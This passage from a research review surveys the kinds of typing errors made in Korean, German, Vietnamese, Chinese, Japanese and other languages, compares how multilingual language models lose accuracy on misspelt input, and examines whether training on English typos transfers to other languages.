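| Swapped letters | 3.9% | 6% |
| Spacing | 43.5% | No separate figure |

The Korean figures add up to more than 100% because one error can have several labels. The two languages' error categories don't match exactly, but wrong letters are much more common than swapped ones in both. The languages differ most obviously in spacing errors, which are the most common kind in Korean and which most English generators ignore.

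In Korean, the most frequent letter confusions include pairs on neighbouring keys and pairs that sound nearly the same, so not all wrong letters are slips of the finger. Counting edits doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

### Spelling by ear

Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of their German errors by hand to find out why training on artificial noise had helped so little. They attributed 34% to the sounds of German and 32% to missing letters. The rest included wrong verb forms, swapped keys and extra letters.

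| Belinkov and Bisk's category | Correct | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Tut | Tud |
| Sound | Trotzdem | Trozdem |
| Sound | gekriegt | gekrigt |
| Missing letter | erfahren | erfaren |
| Missing letter | selbst | sebst |
| Swapped letters | Eltern | Eltren |

"Tud" is a natural mistake because a "d" at the end of a German word sounds like a "t". But sound errors can be hard to distinguish from missing letters. "Trozdem" and "gekrigt" each lack one letter, and the writer of "erfaren" may well have left out the "h" because it is silent. A random deletion can produce all three misspellings, which fits the large benefit of deletion in Karpukhin and colleagues' German results.

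The percentages are rough because each of the two main categories contains only 13 or 14 errors. With a sample this small, the true share of sound errors in the list could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%.

Writers of other languages also spell by ear, but their misspellings depend on the language's sounds and writing system. Learners of Czech confuse "z" with "s" and "g" with "k", much as German writers confuse "d" with "t". Vietnamese spelling errors often follow regional accents. *A Combination of BERT and Transformer for Vietnamese Spelling Correction* (2024) lists confusion between "ch" and "tr" at the start of a word and between "nh" and "n" at the end.

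A regional accent can also lead writers to use the wrong tone mark. *ViHOS* (2023), a collection of Vietnamese online comments labelled for hate speech, contains "củng" for "cũng" ("also"). The two marks stand for different tones, which people in some parts of Vietnam often mix up. Misspellings can also be deliberate, as when one commenter misspelled words to mock other people's spelling and regional accent.

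### Accents and tone marks

English has hardly any accents, so typo generators built for English don't need to remove or change them. In many other languages, dropping or changing an accent is one of the easiest mistakes to make. German writers turn "natürlich" into "naturlich" or put the dots on the wrong vowel ("näturlich"). Mibayashi and Ohshima note that Japanese writers sometimes omit the small marks that distinguish, for example, "ga" from "ka".

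Vietnamese depends on such marks more than any of the other languages here. *A Combination of BERT and Transformer for Vietnamese Spelling Correction* counts up to 67 letters, including those with marks. Some marks change the vowel and others show the tone, and a letter can have both. In *ViHOS*, one writer typed "noi" for "nói" ("speak"), which could also stand for "nồi" ("pot") or "nơi" ("place").

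Some people type Vietnamese without diacritics. In *How Well Do Decision Models Transfer to Vietnamese?* (2026), removing every diacritic changed 98% of the test texts, and the edits equaled 18% of the texts' length. The study's simulated typing errors changed 90% of the texts, but those edits equaled only 5% of their length.

Most Vietnamese typists enter accent marks with ordinary keys. In Telex, one of the two common systems, an "f" after a vowel adds a falling tone and an "r" adds a dipping one. The two keys are neighbours on a QWERTY keyboard, so someone who aims for "f" in "hà" and hits "r" gets "hả". A QWERTY keyboard map applied to the finished text can't produce this error, because "à" has no key of its own.

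### Endings, particles and spaces

Some languages give a word many endings, and writers can choose the wrong one without mistyping anything. Belinkov and Bisk's Czech source includes "matke" for "matce", a form of the word for "mother". The basic form is "matka", whose "k" has to become "c" before the ending "-e". The error replaces only one letter, but "k" and "c" aren't neighbouring keys. If nlpaug, on its default settings, replaced one random letter of "matce", it would produce "matke" about once in 370 attempts.

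In languages with few endings, writers make similar errors with small grammatical words. *GitHub Typo Corpus* (2019), a collection of corrections from a code-sharing website, includes many Japanese sentences in which the writer left out a particle such as "wo" or "ni", which shows a noun's role in the sentence. Chinese writers often confuse two particles that are both pronounced "de". Many of the most frequent corrections in the corpus's Chinese and Japanese text were to English words, so English typo generators can be of some use for these languages.

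Korean writers have particular trouble with spaces. *Towards standardizing Korean Grammatical Error Correction* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that only about a fifth of native speakers thoroughly understand the spacing rules. One of its examples is 이 옷은 ("this garment") written without the space. Most Chinese and Japanese text has no spaces between words, so this error can hardly occur, but misplaced boundaries can still cause errors when typed letters are converted into characters. One of Si and colleagues' typists entered "tie" for 提额 (*tí é*, "raise the limit") and got 贴 (*tiē*, "stick") because the input method treated the letters as one syllable instead of two.

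### Errors made by input methods

Si and colleagues examined 240 retyped Chinese examples from six people. In 56% of the errors, the typist entered the right pinyin but chose the wrong word from the menu. For example, one typist wanted 里程 (*lǐchéng*, "mileage") but chose 历程 (*lìchéng*, "course"), so a question about a car's maximum mileage no longer made sense. The other 44% of errors began with wrong pinyin.

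Abbreviations can cause further errors. In 31% of cases, people typed only the first letter or so of each syllable. One person typed "y j l" for *yào jìn lì* ("must try our best") and ended up with *yào jì liàng* ("dose of medicine"). The words offered also depend on the software, so the researchers had each sentence retyped with three input methods.

The participants had to type at a pace of 40 characters a minute and couldn't make corrections, and their texts differed from the originals by 17 to 19% of their characters on average. In everyday writing, people would correct many of these errors. They would probably notice gibberish more often than a plausible but wrong word, so wrong choices from the menu may make up more than 56% of the errors that remain in finished text.

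Japanese has the same problem. Mibayashi and Ohshima give the example of "sanka", which can become 参加 ("participation") or 酸化 ("oxidation"), and a longer one in which 機械学習 ("machine learning") becomes 機会学習 ("learning opportunities"). In *Building a Japanese Typo Dataset from Wikipedia's Revision History*, Tanaka, Murawaki and colleagues (2020) collected over half a million pairs of Japanese errors and corrections. They gave wrong kanji conversions a category of their own, alongside wrong, missing and extra characters. A wrong conversion may share only its pronunciation with the right text, so comparing the two character by character won't show that they are related.

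People can also forget which mode the keyboard is in. Someone who types "minecraft" with the Japanese input method on gets みねcらft, a mixture of two scripts. Vietnamese typists make the opposite mistake when they forget to switch on their input method. *Hierarchical Transformer Encoders for Vietnamese Spelling Correction* (2021) gives the example "haf nooij" for "hà nội", the name of the capital. In both cases, the keystrokes are correct for the intended text, but the results don't look like English typos.

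A milder Japanese error is writing Latin letters and digits at full width, so that "AI" becomes "ＡＩ". People can read this easily, but computers store the full-width letters as different characters, so a tokenizer may split them differently.

### Who made the errors

Differences in errors between languages can easily be confused with differences between kinds of writer. Belinkov and Bisk took their French errors from Wikipedia editors, their Czech errors from learners, and their German errors from both groups. The wrong endings in the Czech list may therefore reflect the writers as much as the language.

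Yoon and colleagues compared the errors of learners and native speakers of Korean. They collected 28,426 sentences from learners' essays and 17,559 sentences from native speakers. More than half of the native speakers' errors were in spacing. The learners made more errors in nouns, particles and verb endings, such as writing "I wait" for "I waited".

The native speakers wrote down sentences that a computer read aloud. Spaces can't be heard, so dictation may have increased the share of spacing errors. But dictation can't be the whole explanation, since spacing errors were also the most common typing errors in the collection that Lee and Lee used.

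A generator modelled on learners' essays would therefore train a Korean model on many errors that native speakers seldom make. The reverse is also true, and an assistant for travellers or immigrants may need training on both kinds of error. The distinction probably matters less for slips of the finger, which depend more on the keyboard than on how well the writer knows the language.

Larger collections reduce the problem of small samples, but their errors still depend on who wrote the text. The test set of *VSEC* (2021), a Vietnamese spelling corrector, has 11,202 errors in 9,341 sentences, but the researchers deliberately chose low-quality documents. The errors are of 4,582 types, each occurring 2.4 times on average, so a list of misspellings would have to be very long to cover most of the ones people make.

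### Which errors do English generators produce?

Stickland and colleagues expected training on English errors to help most in languages that share those errors. The table shows which types of error English generators can imitate. For each type, it lists the languages with examples in the studies above, plus English where the error is familiar. Writers in unlisted languages may also make the error.

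| Error type | Languages | Do common English generators produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, extra, missing or swapped letter | English, German and other languages with one key per letter | Yes, with the right alphabet and keyboard map |
| Slip inside a syllable block | Korean | No, they change whole blocks |
| Slip before conversion | Chinese, Japanese | No |
| Joined letters separated | Hindi | Partly, by random deletion |
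| Spelling by sound | English, German, Czech, Vietnamese, Korean | Lists cover English only; random deletion produces a few others |
| Homophone the writer confuses | English, French, Chinese | Rarely, and mostly from lists |
| Wrong word chosen from a menu | Chinese, Japanese | No, but NL-Augmenter has a function for Chinese |
| Missing or wrong accent or tone mark | Spanish, French, German, Turkish, Vietnamese, Hindi, Japanese | Only by chance |
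| Wrong ending, particle or preposition | French, German, Czech, Korean, Japanese, Chinese | Only by chance |
| Missing or extra space | English, Korean | A few do, such as TextBugger, which adds spaces |
| Input method in the wrong mode | Japanese, Vietnamese | No |

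## Are models weaker on typos in other languages than in English?

Typos seem to hurt performance more in some languages than in English, most clearly in Hindi and Bengali, but the evidence is mixed. In recent studies, Zhao and colleagues found that English was usually among the languages that lost the least performance, but Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi found in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* that English lost the most on one major test.

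### Keyboard typos: English usually loses little

Zhao and colleagues tested nine models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, each before and after instruction tuning. The Gemma and Qwen models were trained on text in many languages, and the OLMo models mostly on English. The researchers did no further training and gave each model three solved examples before each question. Their keyboard-based typo generator, MulTypo, did not change numbers.

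The table shows how much each family's average score changed with one typo for every ten words. Changes are in points, with the change relative to the clean score in brackets.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +1.1 (+2.0%) | −3.5 (−5.6%) | −1.7 (−3.0%) |
| German | −0.8 (−1.5%) | −2.1 (−4.0%) | −2.6 (−6.4%) |
| French | −1.5 (−2.8%) | −1.8 (−3.3%) | −2.9 (−6.3%) |
| Greek | +0.1 (+0.2%) | −3.1 (−6.5%) | −2.0 (−5.1%) |
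| Russian | −6.8 (−11.9%) | −2.6 (−4.7%) | −6.6 (−15.8%) |
| Arabic | −5.0 (−9.7%) | −2.6 (−5.5%) | −2.1 (−6.9%) |
| Hindi | −4.3 (−9.4%) | −4.1 (−10.0%) | −2.3 (−8.6%) |
| Bengali | −5.0 (−10.6%) | −6.7 (−17.5%) | −1.2 (−5.9%) |

Zhao and colleagues write that English is consistently the most robust language. Measured by relative drop, this is true of Gemma and OLMo but not of Qwen, which had smaller drops in French, German, Russian and, though only slightly, Arabic. Measured in points, Qwen lost more in English than in any other language except Bengali and Hindi. Hindi is the only language that did worse than English in all three families by both measures.

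The researchers suggest that models handle typos best in languages with plenty of training data and a familiar script, above all the Latin alphabet. Hindi and Bengali fit this explanation, but Russian fits less well because its losses ranged from 4.7% in Qwen to 15.8% in OLMo, even though models are trained on a great deal of Russian text. Two of the three model families also handled Greek about as well as German and French, despite its different alphabet.

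The good result for Greek may be partly due to the choice of tests. The researchers used five, but not all were available in every language, so the averages cover somewhat different sets of tests. The Greek average leaves out school mathematics, which typos affect badly, and a multiple-choice knowledge test. The Russian average leaves out the knowledge test, and the Bengali average leaves out the inference test, which typos affect little.

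Small differences in the table may also be due to chance. The mathematics test, for instance, has only 250 questions per language. Typos are very unlikely to make English questions easier, so Gemma's gain of 1.1 points suggests that scores can move by about a point for other reasons.

### Task, model size and instruction tuning

In the inference test, XNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Qwen's score hardly changed at a 10% typo rate, and even OLMo lost less than 10 points at 70%. On school mathematics, Qwen's score fell from around 40 on clean questions to around 27 at the 70% rate.

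The researchers repeated the mathematics experiment with 60 harder problems from the American AIME competition, in five languages. Qwen models' scores fell as the typo rate rose, and generally fell more in Russian and especially Bengali than in English, German or French. With so few problems, each is worth 1.7 percentage points, so this is only weak support for the main result.

Whether larger models handle typos better depends on how we measure the drop in scores. Zhao and colleagues report relative drops for the instruction-tuned models, averaged over languages and tasks. We calculated the point drops in the next table from their scores.

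| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (1, 4 and 12 billion parameters) | 2.4 points (9.9%) | 2.9 points (5.7%) | 2.3 points (3.7%) |
| OLMo (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 1.7 points (9.5%) | 2.5 points (7.9%) | 1.7 points (4.3%) |
| Qwen (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 1.7 points (5.7%) | 4.0 points (8.2%) | 2.9 points (5.7%) |

In Gemma and OLMo, the relative drop is less than half as large for the largest model as for the smallest. Both lose about the same number of points, but the largest model gets far more questions right without typos, so the loss is a smaller share of its score. Qwen shows no benefit from size by either measure.

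At typo rates of 10% and 40%, instruction-tuned models often lost as many points as untuned ones or more. Tuned Gemma models, for example, fell from about 48 to 33 on school mathematics at the 40% rate. This may be partly because tuned models started from higher scores and had more points to lose. Gemma and Qwen scored higher with more solved examples, up to three, but the robustness gap barely changed.

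Translation offers another comparison. The typos are always in the sentence to be translated, so a model has to handle English typos when translating from English and typos in the other language when translating into English. Typos lowered quality less in translation from English, and the difference was clearest for languages such as Armenian and Georgian, which have less training data and their own scripts. BLEU scores for different output languages aren't strictly comparable, though, so this result is better evidence of a difference than of its size.

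### Wikipedia errors: the largest losses in English

Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues instead fine-tuned nine models with 0.2 to 13 billion parameters, each on clean labelled data in all its test languages. For two of their three tasks, they then replaced words in the test data with errors from their Wikipedia collection. They aimed to change a fifth of the words in each text, up to four words.

The table shows the robustness gap on XNLI, in points, for three of the models. XLM-R is a multilingual model from 2019 with about 0.3 billion parameters, and mT5 is a family of multilingual models from 2020.

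| Language | Words with an error | XLM-R | mT5, 3 billion | mT5, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14% | 9.58 | 7.01 | 5.25 |
| German | 13% | 5.85 | 5.11 | 4.36 |
| Spanish | 11% | 6.71 | 5.03 | 4.21 |
| French | 11% | 5.65 | 4.99 | 3.86 |
| Turkish | 15% | 5.43 | 4.51 | 3.41 |
| Hindi | 9% | 3.49 | 4.16 | 5.11 |

English had the largest gap in eight of the nine models and tied with German in the ninth, Falcon. The English disadvantage shrank in the larger mT5 models. The English gap fell from 10.20 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 5.25 at 13 billion, while the Hindi gap stayed at 5.11.

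The other two tasks don't show the same pattern. On SNIPS, the set of voice-assistant commands, four of the five mT5 models had their largest losses in Hindi, although the Hindi test had fewer typos. The losses were tiny, and typos made the largest model misclassify only ten more commands in Hindi and eight more in English. The third task, finding names of people, places and organisations, used artificial keyboard typos because Wikipedia's edit history contains few misspelt names. BLOOM, a model with 7 billion parameters, lost 9.64 points in Spanish and 9.19 in French but only 6.12 in English.

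### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies have only four languages in common, English, German, French and Hindi, and their results conflict mainly on Hindi. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Qwen lost less in German and French than in English, as did most of Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues' models on XNLI. Hindi had the smallest XNLI gap in XLM-R, but it lost more than English in every model family that Zhao and colleagues tested. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues did not test Russian, Arabic or Bengali, where Zhao and colleagues found some of the largest losses.

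Unequal error rates explain part of the conflict. Errors affected 14% of the English words in XNLI but only 9% of the Hindi ones. The Hindi list of errors was the shortest, with 3,300 entries against 9,370 for English, so the program could alter fewer words. Hindi sentences are also longer, so the limit of four errors per text reduced the share of words affected. If losses grow in proportion to the error rate, XLM-R would have lost about 5.3 points in Hindi at the English rate, still far less than the 9.58 it lost in English. Turkish had more errors than English but a much smaller gap, so something else must also have made the English test harder.

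One likely cause is which kinds of words contain the errors. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues found that about half of the English errors were in nouns, verbs or names, compared with 37% of the French, 35% of the Spanish and 29% of the German ones. These words usually matter most for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers had no such count for Hindi or Turkish.

Some of the "errors" in the Wikipedia collection are also correct words with a different meaning, because it includes pairs of words that differ by one letter and that an editor swapped. One of the researchers' German examples replaces "hören" ("hear") with "hörten" ("heard"). On XNLI, such a change can alter the right answer while the label stays the same, so a model that understands the changed sentence correctly is marked wrong. MulTypo's errors are usually easier to recognise as typos.

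Zhao and colleagues tested how much the source of the errors matters by giving a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters three kinds of error in English, German, French and Hindi: MulTypo's typos, errors from the Wikipedia collection, and random edits that ignored the keyboard. They describe MulTypo's effect as generally between the other two, but in their scores it did the least damage in 12 of 15 comparisons. The source mattered much more in heavily altered text. On school mathematics, the model scored 38.8 with MulTypo's typos and 16.4 with the Wikipedia errors at a rate of 70%, compared with 53.8 and 53.3 at 10%.

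Clean scores also differed between the studies. After fine-tuning, XLM-R scored 84.8 on clean XNLI in English and 74.4 in Hindi. The models that Zhao and colleagues prompted were much less accurate on this task. The Gemma model in their comparison of error sources scored only 56 to 58 at a typo rate of 10%, while guessing gives 33. Their models' scores had less room to fall, which probably helps to explain why XNLI was the most robust task in their study and the most fragile one in Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues'.

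Low clean scores can also hide weakness on typos in a particular language. Typos lowered OLMo's Bengali score by only 1.2 points, but its clean score there was 20.3, compared with 57.5 in English. Much of that 20.3 could come from lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, and typos wouldn't affect those guesses.

The amount of training data in a language can't alone explain how much typos hurt a model. mT5 learned from more than 100 times as much English as Hindi, yet all five versions lost more points on XNLI in English than in Hindi. More training data may still help, since the English test had more errors, and more of them were in important words.

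### One result, five rankings

With typos in the input, the XNLI accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter mT5 model fell from 91.28 to 86.03 in English and from 84.33 to 79.22 in Hindi. Depending on the measure, these accuracies and the number of errors in each test can support the conclusion that the model is weaker on typos in Hindi than in English, or that it is not.

| Measure | English | Hindi | Larger loss |
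|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 5.25 | 5.11 | English |
| Points lost ÷ clean score | 5.8% | 6.1% | Hindi |
| Points lost ÷ clean score above guessing | 9.1% | 10.0% | Hindi |
| Increase in the number of wrong answers | 60% | 33% | English |
| Points lost per error in the text | 1.4 | 1.7 | Hindi |

The third measure divides the accuracy loss by how far clean accuracy exceeds the 33.33% expected from guessing. For English, this is 5.25 ÷ (91.28 − 33.33) = 9.1%. The fourth measure is the relative increase in wrong answers. In English, 8.72% of answers were wrong on clean text, so adding 5.25 points raises wrong answers by 60%. The last measure divides the accuracy loss by the average number of typos per example, which was 3.8 in English and 2.9 in Hindi.

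The best measure depends on the question. Points lost show how many more requests will fail, which is what matters to a company deciding whether its assistant is good enough. Relative drops better show how much of a model's ability survives, especially after subtracting the effect of guessing. We need the loss per error to tell whether a typical Hindi typo is more harmful than a typical English one.

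This model probably does about equally well in the two languages, since a difference of 0.14 points is too small to mean anything. XLM-R, by contrast, shows a larger loss in English than in Hindi on all five measures, so its result doesn't depend on how the loss is calculated, although it may still depend on which words contain the errors.

The ranking can also depend on which tasks are averaged. In Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues' overall figures for the same mT5 model, the gap is 2.82 points in English and 2.91 in Hindi, but the Hindi average leaves out the task of finding names. On the two tasks that both languages share, the averages are practically identical.

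The same typo rate can still test languages unequally. The same XNLI examples average 27 words in English, 20 in Turkish and 31 in Hindi, so one typo for every ten words would put about 2.7 typos in an English example, 2 in a Turkish one and 3.1 in a Hindi one. Each Turkish word also carries more meaning, so each typo might do more harm.

### Newer results in French and Japanese

Studies of a single language can't show whether models are more robust in English, but they avoid some of the problems of comparing languages. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, tested six Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on seven tasks in French. When a tenth of the words had a typo based on the French AZERTY keyboard, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 4.0 points, depending on the model. Zhao and colleagues found broadly similar losses in French, of 1.5 to 2.9 points.

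Removing accents from a tenth of the words did less damage than keyboard typos in all six models. Leaving out apostrophes also did less damage, but those errors occurred at only half the rate. The researchers did not remove accents from a few words that would become ambiguous, such as "où" ("where"), which without its accent means "or", so real omissions could be somewhat more harmful. Even so, models don't necessarily handle an error type badly just because English generators rarely produce it.

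Larger models lost less accuracy in this study. Averaged over the three kinds of error at the higher rate, the smallest Qwen model lost 1.8 points and the largest lost 0.7. The smallest and largest Gemma models lost 1.3 and 0.6 points. The benefit of size was less clear for the probabilities the models gave their answers. The largest model in each family lost less accuracy than the middle one, but its probabilities worsened more by one standard measure.

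Typos can also make a model's confidence misleading. Yu and colleagues examined answers that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave a probability of 40 to 50%. On clean questions, 51% of these answers were right. At the higher typo rate, only 34% were, although the model's average confidence was almost the same. A program that used confidence alone to decide which answers to pass to a person would miss this drop in accuracy.

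In Japanese, the drop in accuracy depended heavily on the kind of error. Mibayashi and Ohshima tested eleven open models with up to 20 billion parameters on 384 multiple-choice questions. The table shows average accuracy.

| Error | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9% |
| Swapped keys before conversion | 56.2% |
| Wrong key before conversion | 54.2% |
| Wrong word with the same sound | 60.5% |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | 60.9% |
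| Full-width letters and digits | 61.0% |

Slips before conversion reduced accuracy the most. On questions about everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 85% to 74% or 73%. These figures probably overstate the effect of ordinary slips, because the program replaced a vowel with any other vowel, or a consonant with any other consonant, instead of choosing a neighbouring key.

The small losses in the last three rows also need care, because many questions may have changed little or not at all. A program can confuse words that sound alike only if a question contains one from its list, and it can garble English words only if the question has some. The model did answer some drastically changed questions correctly, including one about game consoles in which "currently" became "original sin".

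### No multilingual results for the newest models

A search of the literature up to early December 2026 found no test of leading 2026 models on typos in several languages. Zhao and colleagues' study appeared at a conference in July 2026, but its largest model has only 13 billion parameters. The French and Japanese studies, both from October 2026, also used fairly small open models.

The closest substitute, *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, covers only English. It tested two small models along with GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which are much stronger than the models above but no longer among the best. The table shows accuracy on school math problems in English with typos generated by MulTypo.

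| Model | Clean | 10% typos | 40% typos | 70% typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8 | 95.5 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5 | 94.1 | 92.2 | 88.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 87.2 | 85.1 | 79.0 | 68.1 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 76.9 | 74.2 | 69.2 | 58.1 |

The study also has results labelled "French", "Arabic" and so on, but these are for English prompts rewritten to imitate learners with those first languages, so they don't measure how models handle typos in French or Arabic.

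At a realistic typo rate, GPT-5.2 lost only 1.3 points. Some of the loss at higher rates was unavoidable, because typos removed information the task required. People who checked a sample of prompts from all the study's tasks judged that 88% kept their meaning and key information at the 10% setting and 63% at the 70% setting. GPT-5.2 was less robust when it had to follow exact instructions. At the 70% setting, the share of prompts on which it met every requirement fell from 78% to 53%.

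Stronger models probably lose less performance to typos in other languages too, since the larger models in the French study did. It is unknown whether the gap between English and languages such as Hindi or Bengali has also shrunk. Testing this would require the same questions in every language, a similar number of realistic errors in each, and separate scores on clean and noisy text for every task.

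## Does training on English errors help a model with errors in other languages?

Many developers have labelled data and a typo generator only for English. They would like a multilingual model fine-tuned on misspelt English to cope with typos in German, Hindi or Chinese as well. Stickland and colleagues conjectured that training on errors seen in English would help more in languages that share those error types. If so, English typos should help with German or Spanish, where people also hit neighbouring keys, but little with Chinese or Japanese, where many errors arise in an input method.

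Their own experiment shows that English errors do help outside English. It doesn't show in which languages, so the conjecture is still untested.

### Five ways to train XLM-R

The researchers fine-tuned the base version of XLM-R on English requests, about 5,000 questions about air travel or 13,000 voice commands. They then tested it on translated versions of the same two datasets, MultiATIS++ and MultiSNIPS, with errors that people had made on Wikipedia. They compared five kinds of training:

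- Baseline: XLM-R learns the task from clean English requests.
- English task-time augmentation: the English requests also appear with synthetic noise, following the recipe of Sengupta and colleagues.
- Multilingual pre-training augmentation: before learning the task from clean English, XLM-R practises predicting hidden words in text with and without human errors, in eight languages.
- Robust Contrastive Pretraining (RCP): the same extra pre-training, with an added term that makes the model represent a sentence and its corrected version alike.
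- RCP followed by English task-time augmentation.

Only English task-time augmentation on its own tests transfer from English, because the extra pre-training uses errors from every test language.

### How Robust Contrastive Pretraining works

The pre-training text consists of sentence pairs. Most are Wikipedia sentences before and after an edit, and the rest come from Lang-8, a collection of language learners' sentences corrected by native speakers. The pairs contain much more than typos. For example, a native speaker changed one learner's "I'm getting to feel better" to "I'm starting to feel better".

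The loss to be minimised has three terms:

L = L(contrastive) + L(MLM-noisy) + L(MLM-original)

MLM stands for masked language modelling, the task XLM-R was originally trained on. The program hides 15% of the tokens in a sentence, and the loss is high when the model predicts them badly. L(MLM-original) applies this to the corrected sentences, so that the model doesn't forget what it learned from ordinary text. L(MLM-noisy) applies it to the sentences with errors, which amounts to data augmentation during pre-training.

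For the contrastive term, the program averages the vectors of a sentence's tokens to get one vector for the whole sentence. For a sentence a and its partner b, it then computes:

ℓ(a, b) = −log [ exp(sim(a, b) ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(sim(a, k) ÷ τ) ]

In this formula, sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The sum runs over every other sentence k in the batch, including b. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The published formula leaves τ out of the numerator, apparently by mistake. L(contrastive) is the sum of ℓ(clean, noisy) and ℓ(noisy, clean) over all pairs in the batch.

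Suppose, with invented figures, that τ is 0.5 and that a clean sentence has a similarity of 0.6 to its noisy version and 0.2 to each of two unrelated sentences. The loss is then 0.64. If training raises the similarity to the noisy version to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.40. Lowering the similarity to the unrelated sentences also reduces the loss.

### English augmentation did best on slots, multilingual pre-training on intents

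The table gives average scores on the misspelt requests, over all test languages and five training runs.

| Training | MultiATIS++ slots (F1) | MultiATIS++ intent (accuracy) | MultiSNIPS slots (F1) | MultiSNIPS intent (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.30 | 89.65 | 61.63 | 90.46 |
| English task-time augmentation | 74.62 | 91.26 | 66.44 | 91.60 |
| Multilingual pre-training augmentation | 67.47 | 93.10 | 66.67 | 93.98 |
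| RCP | 67.45 | 93.80 | 67.69 | 93.79 |
| RCP and English augmentation | 80.68 | 94.57 | 70.20 | 94.53 |

English augmentation raised slot F1 on MultiATIS++ by 12.3 points, more than twice the gain from either kind of pre-training. On MultiSNIPS, the three methods gave similar slot scores. For intents, multilingual pre-training helped more than English augmentation on both datasets. The combination scored highest in every column.

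Without English augmentation, adding the contrastive term that gives RCP its name to pre-training augmentation changed the scores by only −0.2 to +1.0 points. The term may matter more in combination with English augmentation, but the researchers did not try English augmentation with the plain version of pre-training.

They also tested both pre-training methods on finding names and on XNLI, the inference test. RCP raised the score for names from 69.48 to 72.37 and the XNLI score from 74.38 to 75.06, and the version without the contrastive term did almost as well. The study has no results for English augmentation on these tasks.

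Pre-training augmentation looks more useful here than in the English study by Sengupta and colleagues, where it recovered very little. The pre-training here was longer, with 25,000 steps of 2,048 sentences each, and used human errors. It also gave XLM-R extra training in the test languages. Without a comparison model given the same extra training on clean sentences only, we can't tell how much the errors contributed.

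### Why the conjecture is still untested

The averages include English, which English augmentation was bound to help, but English can't account for the whole gain. XLM-R scored 82.2 on misspelt English requests in MultiATIS++ without augmentation, so even a perfect English score would have raised the five-language average by less than 4 of the 12.3 points. The other four languages must have gained at least 8 points on average, even allowing for a small inconsistency in the published scores. By the same reasoning, the other MultiSNIPS languages gained at least 4 points on average.

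The conjecture is about which languages gain most, but the study gives scores for each language only for models without augmentation. The researchers do say their approach helped most in Hindi, which shares fewer error types with English than German, French or Spanish do. This seems to contradict the conjecture, but the approach included human errors from Hindi, and Hindi had the most room to improve, with a slot F1 of only 42.9 on clean MultiATIS++ requests.

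Several features of the design would make even complete results for each language hard to interpret:

- English augmentation mixed typos with capitals, abbreviations, synonyms and other noise, so any of these could have caused the gain. Capitals don't exist in Hindi at all.
- Language experts judged only 86% of the Chinese test sentences and 92% of the Japanese ones realistic. The researchers required 95% and dropped both languages, which are the ones whose errors differ most from English ones.
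- Turkish was absent from these two datasets' noisy tests. The Turkish version of MultiATIS++ already lacked many diacritics, which made the added errors hard to tell from existing ones.
- The error rate went up to 20% of words in German but only 10% in French and Spanish and 5% in Hindi.

The most serious difficulty is that the models also improved on clean text. The table compares the baseline with the best method on MultiATIS++ slots.

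| Test | Baseline | RCP and English augmentation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.45 | 84.07 | +12.62 |
| Misspelt | 62.30 | 80.68 | +18.38 |
| Robustness gap | 9.15 | 3.39 | −5.76 |

About two-thirds of the gain on misspelt requests also appears on clean ones. On MultiSNIPS, the share was three-quarters (6.38 of 8.57 points). The smaller robustness gap is a real benefit, but most of the improvement comes from the model getting better at the task in other languages, with or without typos. Stickland and colleagues similarly concluded that their approach mostly improves representations overall.

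The models' mistakes fit this explanation. After training on clean English, XLM-R often labelled ordinary words in other languages as slots. In one German request, it labelled "uber", a misspelling of "über" ("via"), as an airline code. The best method reduced such mistakes from 315 to 21 in the misspelt German requests and from 208 to 19 in the clean ones.

The study doesn't report scores on clean text for models trained with English augmentation alone, so the gain of at least 8 points in other languages could come from robustness to typos, better transfer of the task itself, or both.

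### Noise in French, errors in other languages

Translation offers a more direct test. Pan, Supryadi and Xiong (2023), in *Is Robustness Transferable across Languages in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation?*, trained small models from scratch to translate TED talks from several languages into English. They added noise only to the French sentences, then tested the models on noise in every language.

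They trained separate models on character noise, which inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped letters, and on word noise, which did the same to whole words. Each kind of noise affected about a tenth of the words. The table shows how many BLEU points a model trained on clean text lost under each kind of noise, and the share of that loss recovered by training on noisy French.

| Language | Lost to character noise | Share regained | Lost to word noise | Share regained |
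|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 17.7 | 77% | 14.8 | 52% |
| German | 12.7 | 19% | 11.2 | 14% |
| Spanish | 14.5 | 24% | 12.8 | 23% |
| Italian | 13.4 | 25% | 12.2 | 18% |
| Arabic | 9.1 | 27% | 8.8 | 34% |
| Japanese | 2.0 | 40% | 5.5 | 47% |
| Chinese | 0.8 | 88% | 5.9 | 44% |

Robustness transfers to other languages, but the gain is much larger in the language of the training noise. Training on French character noise regained about three-quarters of the score lost to character noise in French, compared with about a fifth to a quarter in German, Spanish, Italian and Arabic. The shares regained in Japanese and Chinese mean little because character noise lowered those scores so little, and clean scores in those languages also rose by 0.3 and 0.5 points.

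Arabic gained as much as the European languages despite its different script, which the researchers call surprising. The artificial noise may explain part of this. The researchers made it with nlpaug, which uses Latin letters by default, and one of their Chinese examples replaces the character 一 ("one") with a "t". If their Arabic text also contained stray Latin letters, the model may have learned from the French data to ignore letters that look out of place. Learning to do that would not help with errors Arabic typists make.

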